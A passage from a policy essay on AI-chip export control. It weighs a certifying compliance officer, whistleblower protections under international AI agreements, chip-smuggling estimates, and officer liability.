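A large reward could tempt a compliance officer to let a small problem grow before reporting it. The SEC generally makes compliance staff wait 120 days after reporting a problem internally before they can qualify for a reward, with exceptions for urgent cases. BIS could copy that rule, though servers already on a ship could arrive well before the 120 days are up. The bill covers only violations of export law, so an officer dismissed for refusing to certify a training run would need some other protection.

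### Regulators, treaty bodies and foreign sites

An officer who certifies sales or location could report to BIS, with the same duty to report obstruction that RTX's special compliance officer has. An officer who certifies compliance with an international agreement would presumably report to the body that runs it, which raises secrecy problems. Under the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a technical body would pass everything it received, including declarations and inspection results, to both the United States and China. The Chinese government would therefore receive certificates from American data centers. The officer would need clear legal permission to send a certificate, and the certificate would need to reveal very little beyond compliance.

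Governments might also break the rules themselves. An officer in a country that had secretly decided to exceed a limit could face prison for telling the truth. Treaty proposals therefore rely on many employees instead of one officer. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and hiding a large violation from that many people would be hard. They suggest that relevant employees regularly visit an office secured by the inspectors. Every visit would last the same time, so that nobody could identify a whistleblower by the length of the visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also proposes guaranteeing whistleblowers asylum.

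Baker and colleagues accept that a government might still succeed by confining the secret to a small, loyal group. They also expect automation to reduce the number of people who need to know. Some workers would still be needed, such as the staff who build and maintain data centers, but they might not know what the machines were computing.

The role is easier to adapt to ordinary commercial sites abroad, but an empowered official must generally be a US person, and a data center in Malaysia might not employ one. A better rule would let the operator appoint a local officer who meets the same conditions on knowledge and authority, and would guarantee that officer a direct line to BIS. The operator would have to agree to this before receiving chips. If the officer lied, BIS could stop future shipments to the operator. Malaysia would also have to agree that its secrecy and employment laws did not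 prevent the officer from reporting.

### The case for and against an AI officer

The best reason to adopt the model is that it brings scattered facts, such as how long a buyer has existed and its electricity supply, to one person who can refuse the sale before the chips ship. The government could introduce the role quickly, without waiting for new chips, and would have a signed statement to compare with the facts later.

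Signed inventories would also help with a more basic problem: nobody knows how many chips are missing. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips smuggled into China in 2024. Epoch AI counts allegations amounting to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents diverted or missing by the end of 2025, although most have not been proved in court. That total would equal a 2% loss at each of 750 data centers the size of the one in Malaysia.

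The best argument against the model is that a signature offers the least protection against the most determined smugglers. A founder can deceive the officer, replicas can fool them, and a smuggler who owns the company can appoint a friend. The certificate may then do harm by making the regulator feel less need to inspect. Routine certification would make this worse, as Britain found with its annual certification of bankers.

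The certificate should trigger checks instead of replacing them. BIS could draw a random sample from every inventory, test some of the chips remotely and send an inspector to check others. The certificate would make those checks easier because the operator could not change its list of chip identities after the inspector arrived. It would also give other employees specific claims to contradict, since even a technician who does not know export law knows whether a row of servers has ever been switched on.

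If technology can verify where chips are, the compliance officer may eventually be mostly unnecessary for tracking location, except to explain repairs and chips that stop reporting. Technology is much less likely to replace the officer in reviewing sales, which requires judging who a buyer is and what it intends. For monitoring how chips are used, Baker and colleagues think technical checks will probably remain possible to evade until research makes substantial progress, whereas interviews and whistleblower programs need little preparation.

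The officer's liability is harder to settle. An officer who has personally checked 149 chips would be foolish to sign an unqualified statement about 20,000 if a false statement could mean prison. But if the officer is liable only for deliberate lies, an operator can keep the officer ignorant. A fairer standard would hold the officer responsible for doing the specified checks honestly and reporting the results, and the operator responsible for the chips. This loses some of the benefit of making one person responsible for everything, but nobody in a data center of that size can know everything the certificate would cover.
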